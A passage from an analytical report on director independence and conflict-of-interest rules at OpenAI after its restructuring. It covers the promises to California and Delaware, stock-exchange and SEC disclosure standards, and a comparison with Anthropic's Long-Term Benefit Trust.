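Taken literally, "could" is a very strict standard, because almost any large investment could compromise a director's judgment. The board must be deciding how much risk is too much, and OpenAI's compliance depends on that threshold. The board has nine members, so at least five have to be independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) listed six of the nine as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince and Ogunlesi, whose firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

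| How the board might read the test | Directors who would fail | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees and managers fail | Altman | 8 of 9 |
| People who run companies selling AI products also fail | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo | 6 of 9 |
| Heads of any large customer also fail | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince | 4 of 9 |
| Everyone with a commercial tie on the coalition's list fails | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince, Ogunlesi | 3 of 9 |

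OpenAI keeps its promise only under the first two readings. The coalition marked the promise "potentially noncompliant", but accepted that OpenAI meets it if the test for independence rules out only employees and managers.

The last two readings seem too strict. A bank that pays for ChatGPT has little to gain from the release of a dangerous model, and its chief executive can leave the room when the board discusses what banks pay. But Taylor and D'Angelo run businesses that depend on OpenAI's products and prices, and it seems this could compromise their judgment. If the board didn't count them as independent, it would still have six independent directors, one more than it needs, although Taylor and D'Angelo would be ineligible for some of its committees.

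### The other promises to California

Paragraph 8 is the closest the memorandum comes to a rule about directors' stakes in rival companies. On safety and security issues, the mission is the only thing that OpenAI Group's directors may take into account. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A director's own shares in Anthropic are surely another interest, so voting to delay a model to help Anthropic would break OpenAI Group's charter.

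Nobody can check what directors are thinking about, and directors can hold any investments they like. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions. A model release obviously does, but a chip contract might not, even if it commits the company to building more powerful models.

Paragraphs 10 and 14 require the safety committee's chair and at least one other director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The chair also gets everything that the company's directors regularly receive. OpenAI had a year to designate the other person, who had to be a "current" director of the nonprofit. "Current" might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case one of the directors who sat on both boards would have had to leave the company's board. OpenAI instead appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card*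 accepts that this met the condition.

Paragraph 15 applies only to the company's board. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors the states wanted kept separate from the company, do not sit on that board, so nobody has to rule on their outside interests. If either bought a large stake in a rival, the duty of loyalty would still apply, and OpenAI's conflict policy presumably would too, but the independence test would not.

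Under paragraph 16, OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict policies, though the memorandum doesn't define "robust". The company's board must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, and every committee member must be an independent director. This rule is a little circular, because the full board, including any directors with conflicts, decides who is independent enough to join the committees.

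The Foundation has to approve changes to OpenAI Group's governance guidelines, so OpenAI Group can't loosen the independence standard alone if it is in those guidelines. But nine of the eleven people approving a change would also be on the OpenAI Group board that requested it.

Paragraph 21 requires annual training for everyone who serves on both boards, so that they understand that their duties are to the mission and not to "private or other interests". The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, which is slightly awkward because a company employee is teaching the charity's directors when to put the charity first. Training may help a director who hasn't noticed a conflict, as Brockman said he hadn't with Cerebras, but it won't do much about one who has noticed and stays quiet.

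Not For Private Gain's *November Update* quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". Under the memorandum, members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. His staff could use these meetings to ask why the board considers Taylor independent, though the public might not hear the answer.

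OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a new mission or a transfer of control, but these do not include a new independence standard. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Because the promise depends on the board's own determination of independence, the state would probably have to show that the board made no determination or made it in bad faith. That is much harder than persuading a judge that a particular director has a conflict.

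### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) largely match California's, including the rules on safety decisions and on directors who serve only the nonprofit. The announcement does not mention independent directors or conflict policies. According to Not For Private Gain, Jennings's formal statement covers both, and it also lets the company's board decide which directors are independent.

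OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broader than California's list. Deciding to stop treating customers' chief executives as conflicted might qualify, but OpenAI would first have to consider the change significant.

American stock exchanges also let boards decide whether their own members are independent, so it was not unusual for the two states to trust OpenAI's board with that decision. An attorney general's office is also not set up to vet directors' share portfolios. However, OpenAI's board is accountable mostly to itself, unlike the boards of listed companies, which also answer to shareholders.

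### What is public about the conflict policy

In March 2024, after a law firm finished reviewing Altman's firing, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy and adopting new governance guidelines. The House Oversight Committee, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman.

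Outsiders know that OpenAI has a policy, that a committee has had the job of applying it, and what Altman and others told a court about a few deals. They don't know whether a stake in a rival counts as a conflict, how large it has to be, or whether a director must report what their venture fund owns. Because Taylor is the chair, it is also unclear who handles Taylor's conflicts. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the company's three independent committees existed or of who was on them.

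For years, OpenAI told the IRS that members of the public could ask to see its conflict-of-interest policy. WIRED reported in January 2024 that OpenAI refused when the magazine asked to see it.

Publishing the conflict-of-interest policy would do OpenAI little harm, since it presumably contains definitions and procedures, much like the IRS's published sample. There are good reasons to keep some other records private. A director's annual disclosure might list a family's entire savings, and the minutes of a chip negotiation would be useful to other suppliers.

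### Requests for the standard and the names

In September, Not For Private Gain asked for the board's independence standard and the names of the independent directors, a more modest request than the coalition's criticism of OpenAI might suggest. OpenAI's website already described seven people as independent in mid-2026, before Vélez and Vince joined. But one of the seven was Kolter, who isn't on the company's board, so OpenAI seems to have used the word more loosely there than it is used in paragraph 15.

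The coalition points out that Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. That is a reason to ask how much the banks pay and on what terms, but it isn't evidence that either director has favoured OpenAI or received anything from it. Still, OpenAI advertises both relationships on its website, which makes the board's silence about them harder to justify.

The coalition also asked how directors manage their duties to both organisations, including examples of when those duties had conflicted, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. If Kolter and Christiano's only legal advice came from the company that Taylor chairs, they would struggle to press any doubts they had about his independence.

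Those two directors are the obvious alternative to the company's board to judge independence. They would not be judging their own, and their committee has shown that it can say no. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. But both directors are part-time. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive. Reviewing nine people's finances every year would take at least a lawyer and probably an accountant.

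James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked for more than the coalition did. In a letter to Altman on May 8, 2026, he requested a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts, every conflict policy for directors and officers since 2015, and all documents about the audit committee. He set a deadline of May 22.

The old policies would be especially useful because they would let someone compare the rules that applied when Altman first proposed working with Helion with the ones OpenAI adopted after the crisis, and see whether the newer rules would have changed anything. But the letter was a request, not a subpoena. Neither the committee nor OpenAI has to publish a reply, so the public might learn nothing even if OpenAI cooperates fully. Comer's stated interest is also narrower than director independence. The committee is looking at whether charities' money inflates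 the value of companies in which their executives or board members own shares. That concern fits Helion well but hardly applies to a passive stake in a rival.

Ten state attorneys general signed the letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinise Altman's dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. SEC staff can question a company's draft prospectus, and the agency normally publishes those exchanges after the review ends. The letter could therefore lead to public answers about Altman's stakes, but only if OpenAI goes ahead with a listing.

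### The mission report and the tax return

OpenAI also promised California that the company would publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September and does not appear to have done so since.

The report might not settle much, because the memorandum doesn't require it to cover conflicts or independence. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. The directors would therefore be choosing how much to reveal about themselves.

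Anthropic (2026) has published a report of this kind and plans to publish one every year. None of its five main chapters is about directors' outside interests, but it ends with a commentary from the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI could similarly give Kolter and Christiano a chapter to report how many conflicts directors had declared that year and what the board had done about them.

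The Foundation's latest Form 990 is its first since the restructuring. On the form, a charity must state how many of its board members are independent and, if it says it monitors and enforces its conflict-of-interest policy, describe how.

Even a complete response would leave most of the coalition's questions unanswered. The form gives only the number of independent members, using the tax agency's definition, under which stakes in rivals don't count. It also covers the Foundation's board, while paragraph 15 is about the company's. The 2025 return includes only the first two months of the new structure, before Vélez, Vince and Christiano joined.

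Ellen Aprill, one of the nonprofit law specialists who traced OpenAI's earlier structure, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed "because they're not required to make very much public". A stock market listing would require them to disclose somewhat more.

### What a stock market listing would add

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange each have their own definition of an independent director. Both exclude recent employees and people who have received more than $120,000 in a year from the company, apart from fees for serving on the board. Both also exclude executives of businesses that trade heavily with the company, but they measure this differently:

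- **Nasdaq** compares the payments with the revenue of whoever received them. The limit is 5% of that revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.
- **The New York Stock Exchange** compares them with the revenue of the director's own business, whichever way the money went. The limit is 2% of that revenue or $1 million, whichever is more.

Suppose a director runs a start-up that has $200 million in revenue and pays OpenAI $10 million a year. The director would fail the New York Stock Exchange's test because its limit would be $4 million. Nasdaq would base its limit on OpenAI's revenue instead. If that revenue were $40 billion, the limit would be $2 billion, ten times the start-up's own revenue. OpenAI's choice of exchange could therefore determine whether someone in Taylor's position passes.

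The limits matter much less for big banks. BNY takes in roughly $20 billion a year, so even in New York it would have to pay OpenAI about $400 million before Vince failed the independence test.

The board must still decide whether a director who stays under these limits is independent. Nasdaq's rule excludes anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, "would interfere" with independent judgment. This standard is weaker than the promise to California, which excludes interests that "could" compromise that judgment. The New York Stock Exchange's test is whether the director has a material relationship with the listed company, and under its guidance, owning a lot of the company's stock is not by itself a bar. Neither exchange has a specific test for shares in a competitor. The board of a Nasdaq-listed company could decide that such shares would interfere with a director's judgment,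 but it doesn't have to.

OpenAI may not have to meet the stock exchanges' main requirement, a majority of independent directors, because a company is exempt if a single holder has more than half of the votes for electing directors. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so the company would probably qualify. It would still need an independent audit committee and be bound by its promises to the two states.

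Disclosure to the SEC would probably be the bigger gain. A company selling shares to the public has to name its independent directors, identify the definition of independence it used, and describe its policy for approving deals with insiders. It must also describe the types of relationships the board considered in deciding that each director was independent, which is why Meta told its shareholders about Andreessen's connection to WaveForms. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to provide most of what Not For Private Gain requested, whether or not the mission report had done so.

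The prospectus must also list deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or one of their close relatives has a material interest. But a deal normally doesn't have to be listed if that person's only link to the other business is a shareholding, and the company's insiders together own less than 10% of that business.

Altman's one-third stake in Helion is far above that limit, so OpenAI would have to disclose any substantial purchase of power from the company. Altman's and Brockman's known stakes in Cerebras are far below it. Unless D'Angelo's stake exceeds the limit, OpenAI could describe its $20 billion contract with Cerebras in detail without mentioning that OpenAI insiders owned shares in the company. Even Altman's stake in Reddit, worth more than $600 million, was only about 9% when Reddit listed.

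Exempting holdings below a set percentage makes some sense for a small supplier, since a 2% stake in a $10 million business is worth only $200,000. For companies worth tens of billions of dollars, the same rule exempts holdings large enough to influence almost anyone.

A director with 2% of a competing lab would usually have no deal to disclose. Even if the rival were publicly traded, its shareholders generally wouldn't have to identify themselves until they owned more than 5%. The director's biography in the prospectus would cover jobs and seats on other publicly traded companies' boards, but not the shares in the rival.

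### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Christiano once served, elects four of its seven directors. According to the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trustees are "financially disinterested" and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

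Whether someone is "disinterested" again depends on what they must be independent of. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as insulating trustees from "financial interest in Anthropic", which is close to OpenAI's 2023 test. Anthropic's wording would exclude a trustee with $10,000 of Anthropic shares but accept one with $10 million of OpenAI shares.

A trustee's stake in a rival would matter because trustees do more than fill board seats. According to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, they also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, so they presumably hear about some of them in advance. Any rule against trustees holding such stakes would have to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described who elects each director. Anthropic filed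 it later that month as an exhibit to its prospectus, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it.

The exhibits also include Anthropic's charter and its agreement with early investors, where a company would normally put any waiver of corporate opportunities. Before the listing, Anthropic's preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Start-ups often grant such waivers for directors who are partners at venture firms.

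The trust's requirement covers the trustees, not the directors they elect. In October, three of the trust's four seats belonged to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant. A drug company is a plausible customer for an AI lab, so Narasimhan's position resembles that of Vélez and Vince, except that people with no shares in Anthropic chose him and can remove him.

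How much that helps depends on who picks the trustees. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones, and trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the selection could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

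Anthropic's founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. They can also overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Because of its voting structure, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. The same status would exempt OpenAI from needing a majority of independent directors.

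Anthropic deals with some conflicts of interest by issuing a class of nonvoting shares. Companies that sell it computing power also lend it money and buy its shares, so they have the same kind of double interest as a director with a stake in a supplier, on a far larger scale. According to the prospectus, the nonvoting shares are held mostly by "strategic business partners". These shares let them profit from Anthropic's growth without giving them a say in who sits on its board.

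Anthropic also has at least one rule about competitors. Employees are to receive special voting stock, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to decide which companies are its rivals, as it would to ban directors from holding stakes in them. But the rule as Rijo describes it is about taking a job, so an employee who bought shares in a competitor would keep the voting stock.
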